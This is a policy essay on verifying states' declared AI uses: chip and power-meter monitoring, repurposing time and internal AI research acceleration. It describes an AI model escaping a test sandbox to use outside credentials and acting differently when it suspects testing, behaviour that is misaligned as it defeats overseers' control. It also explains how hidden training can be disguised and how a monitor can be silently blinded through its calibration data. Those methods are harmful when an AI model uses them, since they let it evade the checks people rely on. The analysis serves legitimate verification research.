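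The basic technology is on sale, but it solves an easier problem. A hospital renting a server already trusts Nvidia, whereas Beijing would have to trust an American company's keys, and Washington would have to trust Huawei's for any data centre that ran on Chinese chips. Current features establish what software started up, but an inspector would also need to know which models and data that software then used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this as an unsolved problem and warns that states might have to replace insecure chips. Baker and colleagues nevertheless think that chips could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any other layer of verification.

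A simpler approach is to read the counters that chips already keep. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of them once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. These counters reveal no code, weights or data, and reading them does not slow the machine. Their classifier recognised training about 98% of the time across nine types of chip, but only 43% of the time under the disguise that was hardest to detect among those they tried.

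A company or regulator could use this method now if the operator cooperates. Between rivals it has a basic flaw, because the operator controls the software that reads the counters and could make it report anything. Monitoring software that could prove it was genuine would fix this, but it does not yet exist, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

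### How much work does a power meter rule out?

The checking state owns the meter on the electricity supply, so the operator can't edit its readings. Every calculation uses energy, so a total that is too high for the declared work would suggest that other work is running too. Kimpson and colleagues worked out how much extra work a meter could miss.

Their difficulty is that the same number of calculations can use very different amounts of energy, depending on the precision of the numbers, the data and the speed of the chip. On an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, the cost ran from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The checking state has to accept any total that honest work could explain. The most hidden work it could miss is therefore

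[(r_high − r_low) × D + E] ÷ r_hidden.

Here *D* is the number of declared operations, and r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that each might use. *E* is the uncertainty about everything else on the meter, such as idle circuits, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could need. If inspectors can confirm the precision of the declared work, the range for a declared operation narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, while a hidden one might need only 0.51. The uncertainty about each declared operation could therefore conceal about two hidden ones. Hidden work is also limited by the time the declared work leaves free on the chip.

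Combining the two limits, Kimpson and colleagues found that the meter could miss hidden work equal to at most 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because chips run some kinds of arithmetic faster than the kind declared. This is a pessimistic bound that no real schedule may reach. They also ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one with only declared work and one with hidden work added. The hidden work reached 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The most hidden work the meter could miss on this chip lies between those two figures, and either would be a very large amount.

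The bound would fall to 0.34 if the checking state re-ran the declared work and measured its energy, and if inspectors could also read the chip's clock speed. No deployable method exists for reading the clock speed, and without that reading the bound would stay near 1. Assuming that the hidden work resembles a particular kind of real model, and that the chip is never cold, lowers the bound to 0.059.

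Even that best case is too coarse for the minister. If it held across Eastport's 18,000 chips answering queries, it would leave room for undeclared work equivalent to about 1,060 chips, nearly six times the 180 that a cyber unit might use. It is unknown whether it would hold. The tests used one type of chip and read energy use from the chip's own counter, and Kimpson and colleagues expect an external meter to add uncertainty. They leave open how to extend the calculation to a building full of chips.

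### Telling training from inference

A power meter is better at the cruder task of distinguishing training a model from running one (inference). Training repeats a cycle in which the model processes some text, then the chip calculates how each weight should change and updates the weights. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less current, which leaves a pattern that inference lacks.

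Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 openly available models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data.

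Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. They tested the detector on each disguise after teaching it only the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but between 48% and 88% for the fourth. An extra rule raised that to at least 98%, but they wrote the rule for this particular disguise, so its success is weak evidence that it would work against a new one.

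The detector also performed poorly on another team's recordings. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) ran two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published versions on his own recordings. One caught every run that mixed training with inference, but it also labelled all the ordinary work of reading users' prompts as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of that ordinary work but missed one of the mixed runs. Both teams used H200 chips hosted by the same company, Amodo Design, so the differences between a laboratory and a foreign data centre would probably be larger.

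Kimpson tried a method that needs no examples of cheating. He recorded a chip doing only declared work: reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Software learned what those recordings looked like, then raised an alarm at anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second stretches of training, including training under five kinds of disguise. On a separate day of recording, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds.

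The false-alarm rate was one in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the test shows little about a busy chip. If 18,000 chips each raised an alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors at Eastport would receive about 2,000 an hour. They would have to combine signals from many chips before investigating anything, and nobody has yet shown how well that works with this method. The tests used one chip running a small model of 168 million weights, and the operator did not adjust its disguises to the monitor.

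An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. The alarm sounded almost continuously during ordinary scientific computing, correctly, because nobody had declared that work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts an inquiry but does not prove a violation.

### When a quiet monitor has stopped working

Kimpson's monitor learns what declared work looks like from one set of recordings and uses a second set to decide how strange a reading must be to trigger an alarm. His most important result for declarations came when he left idle time out of both sets, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. Inspectors would soon notice and fix that problem.

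When he left idle time out of only the learning set, the monitor rated idle readings as abnormal. But the recordings used to set the threshold still included idle time, so the threshold rose high enough for those readings to pass. Hidden training also fell below the new threshold, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It raised no alarms on declared work either, so its output looked the same as it would have with an honest operator.

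This failure can happen without cheating, because an inspector could forget to record one kind of work. An operator could also cause it by interfering with the recordings, so Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness them. The recordings should also cover several days, because a check based on a short recording from a single day flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

Inspectors can test a monitor by running a workload they know is training. The working monitor flagged all of it, while the blinded one flagged 0.17%. This test would expose that failure, but Kimpson found other failures in which a monitor still detected obvious training but missed a subtler mixture. Nuclear scientists face a similar problem when they check warheads against a reference warhead, because they first need to know that the reference is genuine.

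This means a declaration has to be complete for technical reasons as well as diplomatic ones. If an entry is as vague as "health services, several regions", the engineers have nothing to record. A state that wanted its rival's monitor to work would have to list every kind of job its chips do, and update the list whenever it added one.

### Reading a whole building's power

Inspectors may never be able to put a probe on every chip, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what they could learn from a power meter on a whole facility. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power demand rises and falls with them. Chips running inference for many users are not synchronised in this way.

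The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or networks get congested, so the researchers borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a tone in noise as its frequency changes. When the operator made no effort to hide the training, the method recognised at least 96% of five-minute stretches of it, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, which ordinary equipment can do.

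A 1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day, since a day has 288 five-minute stretches. A second test therefore combines the evidence over time and gives a false alarm in about 0.1% of day-long runs. The researchers also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The strongest hid up to 73% of individual stretches, but the combined test caught 87% of such runs within a day. For most of the other 13%, longer observation would not have helped this test. In small-scale trials, an operator using the strongest disguise needed about 93% more computing to train a model to the same standard.

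All the power readings came from a computer simulation. Its training part follows published measurements, but the researchers built the inference part themselves and had no measurements from a real facility to check it against. They also assumed that one large job uses 90% of the power available for AI work, so the method would be better at finding a secret frontier training run than a modest job running alongside a hospital service. Other repetitive work, including large batches of ordinary inference, can also trigger an alarm, so an alarm would again be only a reason to ask questions.

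### What the minister would learn

The table applies the methods to the seven parts of the Eastport declaration.

| Part | What measurement could test | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether the declared weights gave the recorded answers | Demonstrated in research; no facility that rivals both trust |
| Operator | Nothing directly, because chips run the same for any owner | None |
| Class of user | At most the volume of requests, not who sent them | Proposal |
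| Purpose | Whether the chips were training or answering queries | Demonstrated on single chips; simulated for a whole facility |
| Controls | Whether the weights had changed since the declaration, and whether old records still exist | Proposal between states |
| Place | Which hall's cables carried the traffic | Proposal |
| Date | When a new version began answering | Proposal |

Some of these checks would help verify the hospital entry, in which the declaring state promises that nobody will fine-tune the hospital's copy of Heron-3. Fine-tuning would change the weights, and the changed weights would have a different fingerprint. Measurements could also show that hall 1 had not become a training site. The declaring state would find it easier to allow close checks there than in hall 2, although the patients' records would still need protection.

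In hall 2, measurements would show the same model answering queries whether the analysts' work was defensive or offensive. Power readings could in principle reveal more than the tests above tried to extract. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier research in which physical signals and related leaks were used to recover a model's design, its weights and even some of its users' text. A probe precise enough to show what the analysts were asking would be a spying device inside a military building, and fear of such spying is one reason a government might refuse any probe.

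## How quickly can a model be turned from a declared use to another?

Measurements at Eastport could at best show that the cyber entry was accurate while inspectors were there, but the minister is more worried about the weeks after they leave. How worried she should be depends on the model's repurposing latency, the time a state needs to move it from a declared use to an undeclared one that has an effect. An analyst can ask Heron-3 about a foreign power grid in ten seconds, but if a team needs two months of preparation before it can act on the answer, the latency is two months.

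Breakout time, a similar measure from nuclear diplomacy, is the time a state needs to reach a prohibited or feared capability once it decides to. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months.

The closest equivalent for AI is the time a state would need to train a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. If all 18,000 chips that answer queries at Eastport switched to training, and each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages, they would pass that limit in about a day and a half. A run a hundred times larger, which is closer to the size of today's leading models, would take more than five months. But a use declaration covers a model that already exists, so the state has finished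 training, the slowest part, before it declares anything.

### Seven ways to change a use

The table gives rough estimates of how long a change of use takes when the operator wants it and nobody tries to stop it. Most of the evidence comes from companies, because armed forces publish very little about this.

| Change | Time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions to the same model | Seconds | The price of the queries |
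| A new customer | Hours to weeks at a company that vets customers; as long as an order takes inside a government | Paperwork |
| Weaker model safeguards | Minutes, if the safeguards are separate from the weights | Higher risk of misuse |
| Further training on specialist data | Probably weeks | Unpublished, but small beside the original training |
| New tools and data | Minutes for ordinary software; months for some military networks | Engineers and approvals |
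| Moving chips from serving users to training | Hours, if fast links between the chips are in place | Slower service for users |
| Copying the weights to an undeclared site | Minutes to hours | About $500,000 of chips to run one copy |

Giving a model new instructions is the easiest way to change its use, and sometimes a state doesn't need to do even that. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research. OpenAI had used it to develop exploits (working attacks) for 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel of Linux, the operating system on most servers. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, the project cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 per vulnerability. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's owners, who patched them. An attacker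 could have done the same work and kept the results. If the Network Defence Wing did that, its change of use would take no time and leave no trace in the data centre.

### When a change of use is a change of permission

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model, "sharing identical model weights". Fable has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them. Anthropic had released their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* reports that the company described the difference between those two as a configuration it applies while the model is running, separate from the weights.

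A customer can therefore switch from one product to the other without any change to the model itself. This weakens one of the better checks from the previous section. A fingerprint of the weights would show if someone had fine-tuned the hospital's copy of Heron-3, but Fable and Mythos would have the same fingerprint. Inspectors would also have to check the software that screens requests and make sure it kept running after they left.

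OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a small group of testers would get GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities first, followed by customers of Daybreak Blue, an access tier for approved defenders. The public version reviews code and writes patches but refuses to write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI's test results for exploit writing come from the Daybreak Blue configuration, so a foreign ministry that read only the scores could easily overestimate what an ordinary subscriber could do with Astra.

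Permission can come within a day, as when a security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) describes Claude blocking a piece of work in the morning and Anthropic approving the researcher that afternoon. Anthropic has since divided its programme into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives a target of two days for decisions on defensive work and two weeks for decisions on authorised attacks on a customer's own systems, though the two-week decisions are currently taking longer. The highest tier, for tests of critical systems such as power grids, has no target, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. After approval, customers who use the model through Anthropic's programming interface need an administrator to turn on a switch for one part of the account. Customers who reach Mythos through a cloud company wait about five more working days.

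These delays occur because Anthropic has to check customers it doesn't know, but the switch itself takes minutes. A government that runs its own copy of a model can skip the checks, or have an officer do them in an afternoon. Anthropic told applicants in an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program* that customers who mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police pose a higher risk of passing on or repurposing its models' capabilities.

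Restricting a model's permitted uses can take longer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company planned to open Mythos more widely in February 2026 but took four more months to build protections against misuse, according to the Russian-language *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). A government can force a cruder restriction much faster. Soon after the June launch, researchers found a way around the filters and the US government imposed export controls. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone until the controls ended later that month, according to news.at's German-language *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*.

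The meaning of "safeguards on" also changes. Anthropic replaced the 5.1 models with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, about ten weeks later. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust, which would mean that most of the missing blocks were false alarms. The hospital entry at Eastport, which promises for a year that "all of the developer's safeguards" are on, would have remained accurate through a change like this. The entry's model line might also be incomplete, because when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, one of two older models answers it instead.

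### Further training, new tools and more chips

Changing permissions isn't always enough, because developers also train models to refuse. OpenAI measured how often versions of GPT-5.6 completed requests for advanced cyber work, such as chaining several flaws into one attack.

| Version | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, with all safeguards | 1.5% |
| The same model through Daybreak Blue, without the outer filters | 2.0% |
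| GPT-5.6-Cyber, after further training | 95.0% |

These figures come from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Nearly all of the difference on this test came from further training, and almost none came from removing the outer filters. The training mainly changed what the model was willing to do. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on one test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but Sol did better on a harder test of the same skill under the standard step limit. GPT-5.6-Cyber also scored lower than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to the model sometimes writing shorter reports.

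It is unclear how long this training took. Sol reached its first 20 government-approved partners in June, according to The Next Web, and GPT-5.6-Cyber followed on 10 August. Astra began reaching customers on 3 September, and GPT-6 Cyber came out 63 days later, on 5 November. But OpenAI may have started the specialised training before it released the general models, and it spent some of the time on safety tests that a government in a hurry could skip. An army without OpenAI's staff and data might take much longer. Anthropic says that a "helpful-only" version of its models, with no safeguards, exists during training. A government with access to a developer's internal versions could start with one like that and avoid the wait altogether.

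New tools often take only minutes to add. A security team can start using OpenAI's Defense Factory, which looks for software flaws and drafts repairs, by installing a plugin, connecting its code repository and choosing how often to scan it. OpenAI's Red Team tries to break into applications within limits the customer sets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes isolated environments and a separate review step that control which applications the agents can reach. Whoever controls those limits decides whether the agents test their own side's systems or someone else's.

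A model can also go beyond its assigned use without being ordered to, and a government can't give 30 days' notice of a change it didn't order. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed test environment), most of which the model could complete only by escaping. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 also expressed more suspicion that it was being tested, so it might behave differently elsewhere.

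Companies routinely move chips from serving users to training. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed that it used fewer machines to answer queries at night, when demand fell, and used the rest for research and training. Training requires fast links between chips because it constantly moves large amounts of data between them. A data centre built only to serve users might need new cables and switches, which could take weeks or months to install.

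Some training doesn't require moving the chips. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and developers adjust its weights based on how well it does. The attempts are ordinary inference, so chips declared for inference could run them while a small hidden site updates the weights. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online essay its author researched for about a week, suggests that a developer could use 95% of its chips for the attempts and 5% in secret for the updates without losing much efficiency.

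Copying the weights is faster still. If Heron-3 takes up a terabyte, a link of 100 gigabits a second could send it to another site in 80 seconds, and an ordinary office line of one gigabit a second could do it in a little over two hours. The receiving site also needs chips with enough memory to hold it. Sixteen H100s have about 1.28 terabytes between them and cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. Their draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 such chips outside monitored buildings. That rule makes sense for training, because such a cluster would need about five years to train a model up to the treaty's limit. But the same cluster could run a copy of Heron-3 for a small cyber unit.

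### Why an army might need months

A military gets little from a model in a chat window. Before the model can help choose targets, engineers have to connect it to live drone and radar data, which often travels on separate secret networks. Security officials then have to accredit the system, which means formally accepting the risk of running it on those networks. In the United States, this has often taken many months. Commanders need doctrine, the written rules for who acts on the model's advice and who can overrule it. Crews have to train with the system, and testers need to learn how it fails, because a bad target recommendation can kill friendly soldiers. A new version of the model may require repeating some of these steps.

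Attacks on infrastructure involve a further delay. The hackers who cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015 had been inside the electricity companies' networks for at least six months. A better model would find flaws faster, but the attackers would still have to learn how a particular grid works and get access to it. On this view, a state could switch off a filter in an hour but would need much longer to do serious harm, and a rival would have time to notice the preparations.

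Cases with known dates support much of this argument. The Pentagon set up Project Maven, which uses software to label objects in drone video, in April 2017 and first used it in the Middle East eight months later. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but Microsoft did not get it running on an isolated network for American intelligence agencies until May 2024, and the agencies still had to test and accredit it. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February 2026, he gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. That suggests officials expected replacing a model in military systems to take a while, even with other suppliers available.

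Other cases show how much faster a military can move once it has prepared. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. Israel already had the cloud contracts and trained staff. In January 2026 the Pentagon set a goal of putting the latest models into service within 30 days of their public release. It may miss this goal, but it is plainly trying to shorten the delays that underlie the argument that adoption is slow.

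NATO is a recent but less informative example of military use. OpenAI says in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that it gives the alliance's communications agency access to its advanced cybersecurity models, and that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) a month. At the 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, participants built and deployed AI agents for cyber operations. This is the company's own account, and it gives no dates for the approvals or the training. It does suggest that people do some of their learning to use agents in exercises, before anyone needs the agents for an operation.

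A state has to do most of the work of adopting a model only once, and can do it in peacetime for a purpose it is happy to declare, so the case for slow adoption is strongest for a military that starts from nothing. The Network Defence Wing already has 300 trained analysts, a model without cyber refusals, approved tools and a secure hall. To attack a foreign network, it would mainly need to find a way in. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July needed about three days after they last got out of their test environment, although a company's servers are probably an easier target than a power grid.

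### The warning margin

Whether any of these times are long enough depends on the rival as well. The warning margin is the time left over when a government has noticed a change of use and responded to it:

warning margin = repurposing latency − (detection time + response time).

Latency, detection time and response time are all measured in days. The first two start when the state begins the change, and response time starts when the rival notices. A negative margin means the new use has its effect before the rival is ready.

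Suppose, with invented numbers, that the declaring state needs 60 days to prepare a new military use, and its rival needs 30 days to detect the preparation and another 14 to respond. The margin is 16 days. If the declaring state has already prepared under a different declared use and can switch in an hour, the margin is about minus 44 days.

| Illustrative case | Latency | Detection | Response | Margin |
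|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation yet | 60 days | 30 days | 14 days | 16 days |
| No preparation yet, slow detection | 60 days | 54 days | 14 days | −8 days |
| Preparation cut to 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 14 days | −14 days |
| Preparation finished, switch takes an hour | 1 hour | 30 days | 14 days | About −44 days |
| Preparation finished, instant detection | 1 hour | None | 14 days | About −14 days |

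In the last row, monitoring can't give enough warning. Even if an inspector telephoned the minister at the moment of the switch, her defenders would be two weeks late. Better sensors at Eastport wouldn't change that, so either the state would have to take longer to make the switch or the defenders would have to respond faster.

Average detection times can also hide failures. In the two OpenAI incidents described earlier, the company took nine days and up to 54 days to connect a break-in to its own models, an average of about 32 days. If the latency were 60 days and the response time 14, that average would leave a margin of 14 days. But the actual margins would be 37 days in one case and minus eight in the other, so a government planning for the average would respond too late in the second case. Nuclear inspectors can set their goals against a known minimum of seven to ten days for converting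 metal, but nobody has published a comparable minimum for any military use of a frontier model.

Detection can still be useful when the margin is negative. A rival that finds out later can limit the damage, retaliate or publish the evidence, and a state that expects this might decide not to switch. The formula treats the change as a single event, but a state might switch gradually, starting with harmless tests, and give its rival several chances to notice.

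### Which delays could a treaty lengthen or watch?

A treaty can do little to slow a switch made by giving a model new instructions. Keeping logs and re-running samples of them wouldn't delay the change, and only an honest government would wait out a notice period before serving a new customer. Engineers could build the delay into the software, so that a change of permissions took effect a month after someone requested it. But the operator controls the software, so the checking state would need proof that the delay was still in place.

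A more promising idea is to build limits on use into the model's weights. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest designing models that follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help break an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current models after a few years of research. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 suggest it might help, because even with the outer filters removed, the model refused nearly everything on the test until it was trained further. If a state's promise not to attack power grids were backed by refusals trained into the model, breaking it would probably take days or weeks instead of minutes, and would change the fingerprint of the weights. But the state would also have to give up any copy without the refusals, and its rival would struggle to confirm that it had.

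The same paper proposes limiting the links between chips so that converting a serving site to training would take longer. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. The slow connections could carry text for users but not the data for a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but no access to code. To train there, a state would have to rebuild the network while inspectors watched.

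The limit would do much less to hinder specialist training. At the rate assumed for Eastport, 128 chips would do 10^22 operations in a little over two days, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires no approval for runs below that size. A cyber unit might need far fewer operations to fine-tune a model. Link limits would also allow reinforcement learning that does most of its computation on the declared chips. According to the online essay, stricter measures, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, could stop this and gain at least a year, but might take about a year to install.

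Slow links could delay copying, but the delay depends on whether the limit applies to each rack of servers or to the whole building. The essay considers a limit of 100 kilobytes a second on the data leaving each rack. At that rate, one rack would take nearly four months to send a terabyte. If each rack held the equivalent of about 100 chips, Eastport would have about 180 racks for its 18,000 chips. Each could send a different piece of the model, and together they would finish in about 15 hours. A limit for the whole building would be safer but would make it harder to serve millions of users. Scher and Thiergart favour strong security that keeps the weights inside a data centre, combined with close monitoring of that site. This works best against thieves, because a government that owns the model can keep a copy elsewhere before the monitoring starts.

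The delays in military preparation may be the most useful to monitor, partly because the preparation leaves physical signs. A treaty could ban any connection between hall 1 and military networks. Inspectors could check the cables, and a state that wanted to connect the hall would have to install new equipment where they might see it. This is the closest AI equivalent of keeping missiles in silos and space rockets on open pads. The ban would not affect a copy of the model already in a military hall.

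The declaration for hall 2 could list the preparations that the unit has finished as well as its current purpose. The cyber entry might state which networks and tools the model can reach, which operations the armed forces have accredited it for, and when its crews last trained for them. A minister who learned that the Wing had trained for attacks on foreign grids would know that it could switch to attack within hours or days, even if its stated purpose was still defence. Most governments would be more reluctant to share such a list than the original entry, because it would show how ready their forces are.

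## Should states disclose how AI is used inside laboratories to speed up AI research?

The list of finished preparations suggested for the cyber entry would cover a military unit but not the company that built Heron-3, which may be the model's most important user. Internal use means a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones. Much of this is ordinary office work. The part that matters between rival states is AI research, because a model that speeds up research helps build its successor.

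The developer's own researchers leave no customer records like those of Larkfield, the invented security firm, so the only evidence of what they do is in the developer's systems. Even their own government may not have that evidence.

Internal use can also begin well before the public hears of a model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and that its staff were using its newest models for research. A foreign ministry that followed only Anthropic's product announcements would have been judging the company by older models.

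The delay matters because a research lead can grow during it. Suppose the best developers in two countries are equally advanced, and one doubles its pace by using its models for research. In six months it makes as much progress as its rival would in a year, which puts it half a year ahead at the rival's pace. If it has released nothing in that time, the rival has seen none of that progress.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

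On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines the scale's levels. At AL0 AI plays no part, and at AL3 it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it works with no human in the loop.

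In August, Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research work AL4, meaning Claude led it, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. The share of work Claude leads also doesn't show how much it speeds up progress, because if Claude leads the easiest quarter, the harder remainder may still determine how fast research advances.

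The same post described controls on internal use. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a monitor screened every action before it ran. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, and roughly 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work, which Anthropic called a conservative estimate. For internal use, these disclosures are the closest anyone has published to the controls line of the specimen declaration.

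On 6 September, OpenAI published its own measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026) and announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no pass mark, such as a success rate, so an outsider can't say how close a rival's system is to the same point.

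| Published figure | What the company counted | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude leads 26% of research work | Tasks that Claude mostly completes from a high-level prompt | Claude did the rating |
| Anthropic: staff merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2021–2024 | Code added to the company's software | Anthropic thinks it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday | Hours that agents ran, in eight-hour days | Running time is not output, and the count misses some tools |
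| OpenAI: agents succeed more often at researchers' tasks | Tasks whose outcome an AI classifier could establish | People had to intervene in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks |

OpenAI acknowledged other limits. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since the company began counting in January 2025, but researchers also had much more computing power. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and the company says people still choose the research priorities.

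Outsiders have tried to estimate from such figures how much faster research goes. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported the eightfold rise in code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, calculated that every standard economic model he tried implied a researcher more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagreed. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which is a strong assumption because people have less time to read the code. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already argued that Anthropic's staff were very unlikely to be working at four times their unaided speed.

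Staff estimates of their own productivity are particularly poor evidence. In a METR trial in 2025, 16 experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. The tools are far better now, but people may be no better at judging the effect. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff put the latest internal model's effect at about twelvefold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence because employees answered with little effort and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company equally.

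### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR also read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

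From 12 August to 29 October, METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Its staff saw training data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and computing figures, and they interviewed employees. METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast without AI. AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.7, which fits the August statement that AI had not doubled the pace. Only the high end of METR's range would put AI's contribution slightly above two.

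The public can't check any of this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders also can't see how Anthropic's models sorted its Slack messages, or whether a harder set of tasks would show the same doubling. METR thinks the benchmark index may exaggerate, because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

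In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and said that the evidence in the original report would probably not have persuaded METR of the report's conclusion. In its latest critique, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

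A declaration between states could go wrong in the same way. If two governments agreed to tell each other when AI had doubled the pace of research, a state working at 1.97 times its earlier pace could accurately answer "not yet". Its rival would be somewhat reassured, even though the pace had almost doubled. A range, with the date of the estimate, would be better than a yes or no.

### Is the feedback self-sustaining?

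A research feedback loop sustains itself if better AI improves AI research enough to produce the next improvement at least as quickly, without more people or chips. A one-off doubling of research speed does not show that a loop is self-sustaining, because a company can get a large jump from a new tool and then continue at the new speed.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the condition in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Let *r* be the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the total research effort so far. If AI did all the research and the number of chips stayed fixed, doubling the software's efficiency would also double the research workforce. Each doubling would then take

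2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, so progress keeps speeding up. With *r* at 0.8, each takes about 19% longer, and the loop slows down. Eth and Davidson thought *r* was probably above one, but the estimates are rough and come partly from narrow fields of software.

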